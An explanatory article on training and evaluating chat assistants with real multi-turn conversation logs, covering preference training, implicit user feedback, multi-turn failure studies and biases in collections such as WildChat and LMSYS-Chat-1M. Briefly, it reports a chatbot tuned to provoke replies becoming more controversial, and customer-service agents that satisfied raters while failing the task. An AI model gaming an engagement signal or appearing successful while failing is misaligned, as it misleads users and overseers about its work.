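# Using real multi-turn conversations to train and evaluate language models

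## Conversation logs, user feedback and preference training

Developers make a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by taking a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and training it further to answer people's messages. Conversations with an assistant often run to several messages. Users rephrase a question the assistant answered badly, correct a mistake, say thanks or stop writing, and these reactions are evidence of whether the last answer was useful. There is a great deal of this evidence. Kireyev (2026) puts the traffic at hundreds of millions of conversations a day in *RAW*, a study of what users do after a model refuses a request. Companies and researchers use stored conversations to train and test new models, with mixed results.

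### What a log contains

A turn is one message from the user or the model. A conversation log is the stored record of a conversation's turns, in order, along with any data the operator keeps about the user. The operator usually also stores the time, the model's name and an identifier that links conversations by the same person.

Conversation logs differ in how much metadata they include. Of the two big public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, Kireyev notes, while WildChat has one, along with the settings that control how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Without an identifier, researchers can't tell whether ten complaints came from ten people or from one. WildChat's identifier is a hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the network address a message came from. It is only a rough stand-in for a person, because a whole office can share one address. *Adopt ≠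 Adapt* (2026), which follows users' habits over time, discarded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. WildChat also records the time of every reply to the second, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used these times to study whether slow answers drive people away.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) divides each conversation into triples (*x*, *y*, *o*). *x* is the history up to and including the user's latest message, *y* is the model's answer, and *o* is the follow-up message, which is the next message the user writes in the same conversation.

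In an invented example, a user asks a model for an email telling a teammate that Thursday's project review will move to next week. The model writes a long, chatty draft that also discusses the project's budget. The user replies, "more formal, and leave out the budget". The model writes a short, formal draft, and the user answers, "thanks, that's perfect". The model says it was glad to help. The user then asks what 15% of 240 is, gets the answer 36, and writes nothing more.

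This conversation yields three triples, and their histories overlap, since each one contains everything before it:

| History *x* ends with | Answer *y* | Follow-up *o* |
|---|---|---|
| the request for an email | the long, chatty draft | "more formal, and leave out the budget" |
| the correction | the short, formal draft | "thanks, that's perfect" |
| the thanks | a polite closing line | the question about 15% of 240 |

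In the top row, the user says fairly exactly what was wrong with the first draft. The thanks don't show why the user liked the second draft, which may have been for its tone, the missing budget or its shorter length. The sum in the last row is unrelated to the answer before it, so a program that treated every follow-up as a comment on the previous answer would misread it. The answer "36" has no follow-up, so it gives no triple. The user probably left satisfied, but the log would look the same if the user had given up.

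### How developers train an assistant

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict what comes next. A model trained only this way does not behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and assorted fragments of web pages. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

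The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to produce similar ones. Good answers are hard to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So developers also collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The two email drafts are nearly such a pair, but the model wrote the second one with the user's correction already in the history, so the drafts answer different prompts.

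In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) combined these elements into the procedure that Lambert treats as standard. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers. Those scores then guided the training of InstructGPT. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

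To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(*x*, *a*) is the score of answer *a* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) / (exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*)))

The exponential turns each score into a positive number, and the probability that *a* wins is its share of the total. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the choices people made the highest possible probability.

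In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and because an assistant trained on the score alone can end up giving the same few answers to every prompt.

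RLHF requires training several models and generating new answers throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They showed mathematically that an answer's score can be calculated from the assistant's own probabilities. The score is essentially how much more probable the answer is under the assistant in training than under a frozen copy of the starting model. Using this score in the Bradley-Terry formula reduces the procedure to one step, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair and lowers that of the worse one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better.

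Lambert describes preference training (RLHF) in 2026 as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences still matter most for qualities that a program can't check, such as the tone of an email.

InstructGPT's preference data may not reflect what users want. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligned the model with "mostly our labelers and researchers". A contractor comparing the two email drafts would have to guess how formal this team's emails are and whether the teammate should hear about the budget, which the user already knows.

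### Explicit and implicit feedback

User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users say or do next, without a rating. By this definition, a correction such as "More formal, and leave out the budget" is implicit, even though it is direct. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead call corrections explicit and keep "implicit" for cues like frustration or disengagement.

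Ratings are easy for a program to use, but they are scarce. When Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in 2022, 31% of users pressed a thumb button at least once, but they rated only 4–5% of the bot's messages, according to Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. The ratings were also noisy. When crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, reviewed messages that users had marked as nonsensical, they judged 53% of them good. WildChat's users gave no ratings, as *Worth the Wait?* points out, so learning from that log requires implicit feedback.

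Implicit feedback is plentiful but much harder to interpret. Continuing a conversation is often a sign of satisfaction. However, in one of the samples Kireyev examined, users seemed to continue more often after the model refused their request. The margin of error was wide enough that there may be no effect, and Kireyev's explanation is that this sample had many persistent users who retried the refused request.

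Jin and colleagues argue that users' own reactions are a better source of feedback than paid annotators, who judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting and whose output grows only with the labelling budget. This argument is fair but incomplete. A developer can screen annotators, give them instructions and have three of them check the same answer, but can't do any of this with the public.

### Whose answers are in the log

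Training on conversation logs also raises a technical problem that freshly collected preference pairs can avoid, because the logged answers may come from a different model than the one being trained. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy, so they call its own answers on-policy data and another model's answers off-policy data. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in the part of WildChat that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, so training a new model on those answers is off-policy. A statistical correction is possible in principle, but it requires the probability that the original model gave to each piece of its answer, and the logs do not contain those probabilities.

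The email conversation illustrates this difficulty. Suppose a newer model would have written a brief first draft that didn't mention money. The logged complaint about the budget would then apply to a mistake the newer model doesn't make, and the log would have no complaints about any mistakes it does make, because no user saw them.

### History: learning from deployed chatbots, 2019 to 2023

Work on this problem is older than ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "self-feeding chatbot", a small-talk program that collected its own training examples. After each message from its partner, the program estimated how satisfied the partner was. If the estimate was high, it saved the message as an example to imitate. If the estimate was low, it apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and it later trained to predict such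 answers.

The test was to pick the right next message from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, the extra material raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full 131,000 examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. Two smaller findings have held up. The partner's reaction was a far better sign of a mistake than the program's uncertainty about its own message. Feedback on the retrained program also helped 0.4 points more than the same amount of feedback on the old one, an early hint that it is useful to collect data from the current version of a model (on-policy data).

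However, the partners were crowdworkers told to chat, and imitating them made sense only because both people in small talk do the same thing. Imitating the users of an assistant would teach it to make requests instead of fulfilling them, such as asking for an email instead of writing one.

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, studied chatbots whose work was closer to an assistant's. Crowdworkers brought tasks, such as finding recipes, to chatbots that could search the internet, and commented on every answer in some 14,000 conversations. The models improved more from comments on which part had failed, the search query or the use of the results, than from a plain good or bad rating. Comments on the answers of models with about 3 billion parameters also helped improve a model with 175 billion, so off-policy data, collected from other models, were still useful.

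*BlenderBot 3* (2022) proposed retraining its chatbot in large batches on conversations with members of the public, rather than updating it live. Adults in the United States could talk to it if they accepted terms that allowed research use, and Meta later released 353,000 of the conversations with identifying details removed. About 30% of participants tried to provoke the bot or sent it toxic messages, so Xu and colleagues had to filter the feedback before training on it. They combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with crowdworkers' judgements in a reward model, and the share of good responses rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. That gain does not isolate the effect of users' feedback from that of the crowdworkers' judgements.

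Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, took the same deployment and ignored the thumbs. They trained small classifiers to predict how a user would react to a message: whether the user would reply at all, write at least 20 words, or sound joyful. The chatbot then drafted 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the highest predicted reaction. Crowdworkers compared the results with the original bot's messages:

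| Reaction the bot aimed for | Lead over the original bot (points) | Controversial messages |
|---|---|---|
| none (original bot) | – | 17.0% |
| any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% |
| a reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% |
| a joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% |

Optimizing the bot to get any reply from users did not improve it and made it more provocative, possibly because provoked users write back. Optimizing for long user replies won the most comparisons but raised the share of unfriendly bot messages from 9% to 12.5%. Optimizing for joyful user replies was safer. The choice of signal affected the bot's character as well as its quality, even in a small-talk program with 3 billion parameters.

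All five of these studies came from Facebook, later Meta, and its academic partners, and used the company's own chatbots. Starting in 2023, public collections, mainly WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, gave outside researchers access to conversations with much more capable models, including ChatGPT. People used those models for creative writing, analysis and coding. Training models to imitate users was now of little use, so researchers turned to learning from users' corrections.

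## What a conversation shows that a single prompt does not

Users can only correct an answer they have already received, so a collection of single prompts contains no corrections. Jin and colleagues claim that real conversations have three advantages as training data. "Contextual grounding" means that users react to a particular answer while trying to get something done. An "evolving distribution" means that requests change as people's goals and circumstances change. "Diverse supervision signals" means that users correct, clarify, show frustration or disengage, and that developers can learn more from these reactions than from a score.

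These properties overlap, and it is easier to test the case for multi-turn data as four separate arguments:

- Requests leave things out, and later turns fill them in.
- The person who judges the answer is the person who needed it.
- Some failures appear only over several turns.
- The data grows with use and follows changing needs.

The argument about missing details is the strongest. The other three hold only in part.

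### Requests leave things out

The user who asked for an email about Thursday's review didn't mention tone or the budget until the follow-up message. Someone grading the long, chatty draft against the first request alone would have little reason to mark it down.

Real logs show the same pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label turns in English conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, but the assistants asked a clarifying question in only 2% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for. Since assistants rarely ask, a missing detail usually appears in the log only because the user adds it after seeing a wrong guess.

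*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) argues that vague prompts are less of a problem for ordinary users, who can retry until they get a satisfactory answer, than for developers, whose prompts have to work in many situations. Retrying does make vagueness less of a problem for users, but it also lets anyone studying the log find the details missing from the first prompt.

A more serious objection is that a follow-up may reflect a changed wish rather than a bad answer. Someone who asks for restaurants in New York and then says "How about Brooklyn?" may have no complaint about the first list. Researchers disagree even about ordinary messages. Jin and colleagues treat "Could you provide more details?" as a sign of dissatisfaction, while Shaikh and colleagues count "Can you make it longer?" as a sign that the conversation is going well. Either could be right, because people ask for more both when they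 like an answer and when they find it thin. A developer can therefore use later turns with some confidence to work out what the user wants now, but they are much weaker evidence that the previous answer was poor.

### The person who needed the answer

Outsiders are bad at guessing what a user would prefer. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven participants held 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as money and friends. After each conversation, they compared three versions of every answer: the original, a revision that took their stated preferences into account, and one they had written themselves. Three outsiders tried to predict these choices for seven of the conversations. They got between 50% and 72% of the pairwise choices right, where guessing would give 50%. The best of eleven language models scored 64.6% on the full set.

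Seven conversations are very few, but other studies had similar findings. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outsiders' ratings of social chatbots did not reflect the experience of the people who had used them. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outsiders agreed with users to some extent about search conversations, but missed some of their annoyance at impolite or outdated answers. Outsiders also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators judged every turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

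Besides their training, annotators still have one clear advantage over users, which is that a developer can ask them for their reasons, while a user may leave without giving any. Lubrano and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking the users themselves at least ten yes-or-no questions about each answer. This limited their dataset to 200 conversations, compared with over a million in WildChat.

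A bigger problem with relying on users' opinions is that people can be pleased with a wrong answer. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between simulated customers and customer-service agents built on language models. In 57.5% of the conversations the raters found satisfactory, the agent had failed to do what the customer asked. The failure rate for the whole sample was 57.3%, so a good rating did not predict success. These raters were onlookers judging conversations with simulated customers, but in a separate set of maths tutoring conversations, 38.7% of those that people had rated at least 8 out of 10 were also incorrect.

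Access to evidence helped. Bodhwani and colleagues also used an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, and let it see the customer's goal and the agent's actions. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, compared with 20% of those the judge approved. A customer who reads "your flight is changed" can't see whether the booking system shows the change. When a program can check the result, developers should use the program and ignore how satisfied anyone sounds. The user's judgement is useful for assessing tone, level of detail and fit to the situation.

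### Failures that appear over several turns

To find out whether conversation itself causes failures, researchers need to give a model the same task in a single prompt and over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) did this by splitting existing test questions into pieces called "shards". One question asks how long Jay will take to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. It was split into five shards. The first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later ones give the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, revealed at most one shard per turn.

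Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and maths. Every model did worse when the details arrived gradually, scoring on average 39% lower than when a single prompt gave them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 90 to 64 on maths and from 97 to 44 on database queries. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after every turn and received credit for its best attempt.

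Rewording does not explain the loss. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance. Nor had the models lost the ability to do the tasks. Each model tried each task ten times, and its score near the top of its range (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average. The gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. A model that has heard only about the 20 an hour and the target of 60 might answer "three hours" and stick too closely to that when the melting comes up. (The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.)

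Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test. They suspect that real conversations go worse than the simulated ones, because their simulated users always supplied every necessary detail in the end. Real conversations could also go better. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulated users let wrong assumptions pass, whereas a real user might object that the model had forgotten the melting.

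Liu and colleagues also dispute the cause. They write the chance of a response *R* after a conversation *C* as a sum over everything the user might intend, *I*:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

P(*R* | *I*) reflects how well the model does a task once it knows what the task is, and P(*I* | *C*) how well it works out what the user wants. They think conversation harms only the second. To test this, they had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request. Across four tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged above 90 with full prompts, 48.5 when the details came gradually, and 72.6 when the conversation was rewritten. The rewriting recovered a good part of the loss, which supports their diagnosis for that part. But by the last turn of these conversations the model has every detail, and models do well when they get the same details in one list. This doesn't fit their further claim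 that better training alone cannot close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

More recent models still have the problem, but in a different form. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which simulated users reveal details, revise them or switch to a related task. Every conversation ends with the original test question fully specified, so a program can check the final answer. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy, in percent, with each kind of change occurring twice:

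| What changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (single prompt) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| user reveals details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| user revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| user switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The software test has only 50 problems, each worth two points, so the small differences there mean little. The result is clearest on maths, where all nine models tested scored 16 to 22 points lower when the three kinds of change were combined. Switching tasks caused most of the drop. Gradual disclosure alone lowered GPT 5.5's score by only three points on maths, but by 19 on web research.

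Those three points are hard to reconcile with the results of Liu and colleagues, where GPT-5.2's score on maths problems from the same collection fell from 94.5 to 69.6 under gradual disclosure. The set-ups differ in ways that probably matter. Tack and colleagues held back details for only two further turns, and their simulated users announced new information with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention". The direction of the effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on how the experimenter writes the conversation. It also depends on the task and the model, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found with five models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-prompt performance when it could look up documents.

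All of these tasks have checkable answers, unlike much of what people ask an assistant. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for ordinary chat requests by placing up to seven related exchanges before each prompt from an existing test. The prompt still made sense by itself, so the same model answered it with and without the preceding conversation, and an LLM judge chose the better answer. A score below 50% means that the conversation made the model's answers worse. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and the small open model Qwen 3 8B 53.2%. Most models did worse with the conversation, but the effect was much milder than in the cut-up tasks, probably because the model didn't have to assemble the request from pieces.

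Graf and colleagues then trained an early version of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 10,000 extra conversations written by language models. Its score on this comparison rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. With a slightly different mix of conversations the score reached 41.9%, and cutting those conversations down to a single exchange still gave 40.2%, so the extra turns probably explain only a small part of the gain. They helped more on a second measure, which compared the model's answers with GPT-4's. The training also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. Training on preference pairs largely avoided these drops.

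Real conversations rarely allow such clean comparisons. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up question, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. Shaikh and colleagues found that the chance of a WildChat user signalling trouble rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous turn had also signalled trouble. Early mistakes might cause later ones, but a difficult task or a demanding user would produce the same figures.

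Some failures appear only over several turns, so developers who test only with single prompts will miss them. This is a stronger reason to test over several turns than to collect real conversations, since simulated ones exposed most of these failures and can also help fix them. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer in a conversation as they would if they had received all the details at once. The models recovered 92–100% of their single-prompt performance without learning from a stronger model. Developers still need logs of real conversations to find out which of these failures users run into, and how often.

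### Data that grows with use

A company with a popular assistant receives more conversations every day without paying anyone to write them. It is less clear that these conversations follow people's changing needs in a way that improves a model. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of WildChat conversations. They expect "major gains" from a system that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't build one.

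The evidence for diversity is also narrower than the claim, because it covers only how much requests differ from one another, not the kinds of feedback. On this measure, WildChat scored 0.865 and two collections with annotators' judgements scored 0.848 and 0.751, so WildChat's lead over the closer collection is small.

Stored conversations also go out of date, both because newer models make different mistakes and because users change. Jin and colleagues expect users to behave differently as models improve, and to give more feedback if they know that a model will learn from it. To keep up with these changes, developers would have to keep collecting conversations and retraining on them. A proper test of whether conversations go out of date would compare new ones with an equal number of old ones.

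## How conversations are collected, and whose they are

A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' conversations. Outside researchers have to give people a reason to share theirs, and the reason affects who does. For example, a free chatbot appeals to people who don't want to pay for one, and a site for comparing models draws those who enjoy doing that.

### Free access in exchange for logs

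The Allen Institute for AI collected the WildChat conversations by offering a free chatbot. Its researchers hosted two versions, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where people share machine learning models and datasets. According to *AI FICTION IN THE WILD* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), visitors needed no account and were not subject to the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account. In return, they agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations.

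The first release of WildChat contains over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The current release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 4.74 million conversations. Each record includes the full text, time, model, language, hashed IP address, and the user's country and state.

Nobody asked these users about themselves, so researchers can only guess at their backgrounds. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face draws technically minded people. They think free access without a login may also attract people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who want to get a model to write prohibited material. About 10% of the English conversations in the first release are sexually explicit. Karnam and colleagues have the opposite worry, that people may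 hold back when they know strangers will read their conversations, though both effects could occur in different users.

### Comparison sites

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports that the dataset contains a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 IP addresses. A vote gives researchers a preference pair from the person who asked the question. However, many visitors come to test the models, and Gupta and colleagues think this game-like setting changes what people ask.

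Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SEARCH ARENA*, describe a newer section of the site for models that can search the web. In seven weeks it collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The log includes the web pages each model retrieved and its intermediate reasoning. English accounts for 58% of the prompts, followed by Russian and Chinese. Users voted 12,652 times, about once for every two conversations, far more often than people used the thumbs on BlenderBot's messages. Only 22.4% of the conversations went beyond the first question, so the site is a much better source of votes than of follow-up messages.

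### Conversations people choose to share

ShareGPT collected ChatGPT conversations that people uploaded with a browser extension. ShareLM is a similar plug-in that works with several chat services. For ShareChat, researchers retrieved conversations that users had already made public on chatbot platforms. Suh and Chang (2026) drew 50,000 English conversations from each of ShareGPT and ShareChat for *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*.

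People who share their chats were using their normal assistant for their own purposes, which is an advantage over conversations collected through a research website. Selection happens afterwards, because only some people share conversations, and they share only some of theirs. A funny answer or an impressive program seems more likely to be shared than a third failed attempt to fix a spreadsheet, so shared chats are a doubtful source for learning what annoys users. They are also single conversations, with no record of what the same person asked the week before.

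### Legal requests for one's own data

European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues used this right to build InVivoGPT. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and explained how to request their records from OpenAI and pass them on. Participants received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for extras such as uploaded files and their ratings of answers. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have met that condition, and Karnam and colleagues compared their participants with 300 of those 837. An exchange in this table is a user's message and the answer to it:

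| | WildChat-4.8M, all users | WildChat-4.8M, 300 heavy users | InVivoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Days between first and last use | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |

The donated conversations are much longer than even those of WildChat's heaviest users. Participants wrote most of them before hearing of the study, so they had no researcher in mind, although anyone with an embarrassing history could decline to take part. The sample is small and far from typical. It is 61% male, only four participants are 65 or older, and 30% paid for ChatGPT. Other researchers can't use the data, because Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the records and to delete them within three years of finishing the project.

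### Recruited participants and company logs

Researchers who recruit people to talk to a model can choose whom to invite and ask them about themselves. PRISM recruited participants from many countries and surveyed them before they talked to the models, but it is too small to supply the 50,000 conversations that Suh and Chang wanted from each collection. For Anthropic's larger HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers talked to a model under instructions and chose between its answers. However, recruited participants talk to the model because they are paid, and they may have no need for its answers.

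A company's own product logs avoid this problem, since people use the product for their own reasons. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot, the assistant in its search engine. Microsoft recognises returning users by their logins and cookies, which are more reliable than IP addresses. The sample contains 11,905 people who started using the English version between April and September 2024, with all 812,650 of their conversations from those months. The researchers deliberately included many heavy users, who would have been rare in a random sample.

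Microsoft can't release these conversations, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summaries, which may leave things out. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although it is common in WildChat and journalists have written about it at length. The companies may have put it into a broader category.

### Counting conversations and counting people

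WildChat-4.8M appears to include millions of users, and Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of them have a single conversation and about 99% have fewer than ten. Users can only be counted by hashed IP address, so someone who writes from home, a café and a library appears as three people with one conversation each, which inflates the 95%.

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for people who use several addresses. They merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This method can also undercount users, because it can treat two strangers in the same state as one person if they paste in the same popular prompt.

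A few heavy users account for much of the log. In the first release, 34% of the English conversations were requests for fiction, including role play and erotica. The share fell to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues gave each user equal weight by counting only one conversation per user. The 34% figure is still the one needed to decide how much computing power to set aside for stories. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. A model trained on the raw log would learn what readers want from a story mainly from these few people.

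Some of the traffic is hardly conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M begin with a template, which they defined as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, with about 200,000 copies, tells the model to play a character in the group chat of an online game. Other templates ask the model to translate text or extract names from documents, as a program would if someone had connected it to the free chatbot. Most of this traffic arrived in bursts after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that month in their main analysis.

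Templated traffic can also be mistaken for a change in human behaviour. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian addresses. "Self-expression", a category that includes chit-chat and role play, stayed mostly below 10% in 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have broadened their use of the chatbot as they became familiar with it. A program playing a character in a game's group chat could also produce this rise, and the bursts of templated traffic fall in the same period.

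### WildChat compared with company logs

Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same language-model classifiers over the Copilot and WildChat conversations. This table gives the percentage of conversations on five of their 30 topics. Light users were active on 1 to 10 days, and heavy users on 26 or more:

| Topic | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
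| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

On each of these topics, Copilot's heavy users differ from its light users, and even WildChat's light users differ from Copilot's light users in the same direction and by more. To compare all topics at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The divergence between WildChat's topics and those of Copilot's light users was 0.28, compared with 0.19 for Copilot's heavy users. They conclude that WildChat over-represents power users and doesn't represent typical conversations with AI.

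The first conclusion is well supported for these two products. The second needs more than one comparison, because Copilot isn't typical either. It belongs to a search engine, and 62% of its conversations at the start of the study were simple factual look-ups, so some of the gap must come from the products' different purposes.

WildChat can also be compared with ChatGPT, the product it imitates. According to Karnam and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's usage study, people mostly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, looking for information and writing, and use outside work is growing faster than use for work. In OpenAI's published figures, 37.3% of use is work-related. Ma and colleagues applied the same categories to WildChat and got 61.1% for Australia.

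Ma and colleagues think this may partly reflect how Australians use ChatGPT, but much of the gap probably comes from who uses WildChat. In their samples of 8,000 WildChat conversations per country, the work-related share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. These shares, like Australia's, are all above OpenAI's global figure. The label "Australian" is also uncertain because it depends on the IP address. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations labelled Australian, which is hard to explain by the country's population alone. A few heavy users, or people abroad who route their traffic through Australia, could explain this.

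### Telling collections apart

Collections differ in ways that topic counts miss. Suh and Chang tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of seven collections an English conversation came from: both WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2025 set of Arena votes, ShareGPT, ShareChat and HH-RLHF. They removed duplicates and obvious giveaways, such as the placeholders that replace people's names, and hid the assistants' answers. Using a language model's internal representation of the users' messages, the classifier identified the right collection 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

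The classifier recognised HH-RLHF most reliably, at 86%, which fits the unusual way it was collected, from people who were paid and given instructions. It even told the two WildChat releases apart 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although both came from the same kind of offer on the same website. Most of the evidence is in the opening message. In a test with three collections, accuracy was 68.8% with only the user's first message and 72.5% with all of the user's messages.

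A distinctive collection isn't necessarily a bad one, and the result can't show which collection is closest to ordinary use. Part of the signal may come from heavy users who repeat stock phrases, if their conversations appeared in both the training and the test data. That would still be a problem for anyone who trains on the collection. Suh and Chang found that user simulators pick up the characteristics of the collection they were trained on, and that these characteristics remain detectable in the conversations the simulators generate.

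### Users adjust to the model they have

People quickly learn how to talk to a particular assistant. Zhu and colleagues studied the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users, separating what each person asked for from how they phrased it. Regular users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, but new phrasings soon became rare. They estimate from fitted curves that someone with 20 conversations has made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most people settle into their phrasing habits within three to five conversations.

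A new model may lead users to break their habits and experiment again. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and later tried GPT-4 on the same website. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 much more than those last messages differed from one another. The comparison uses only these people's own earlier messages, so the passage of time may explain some of the difference.

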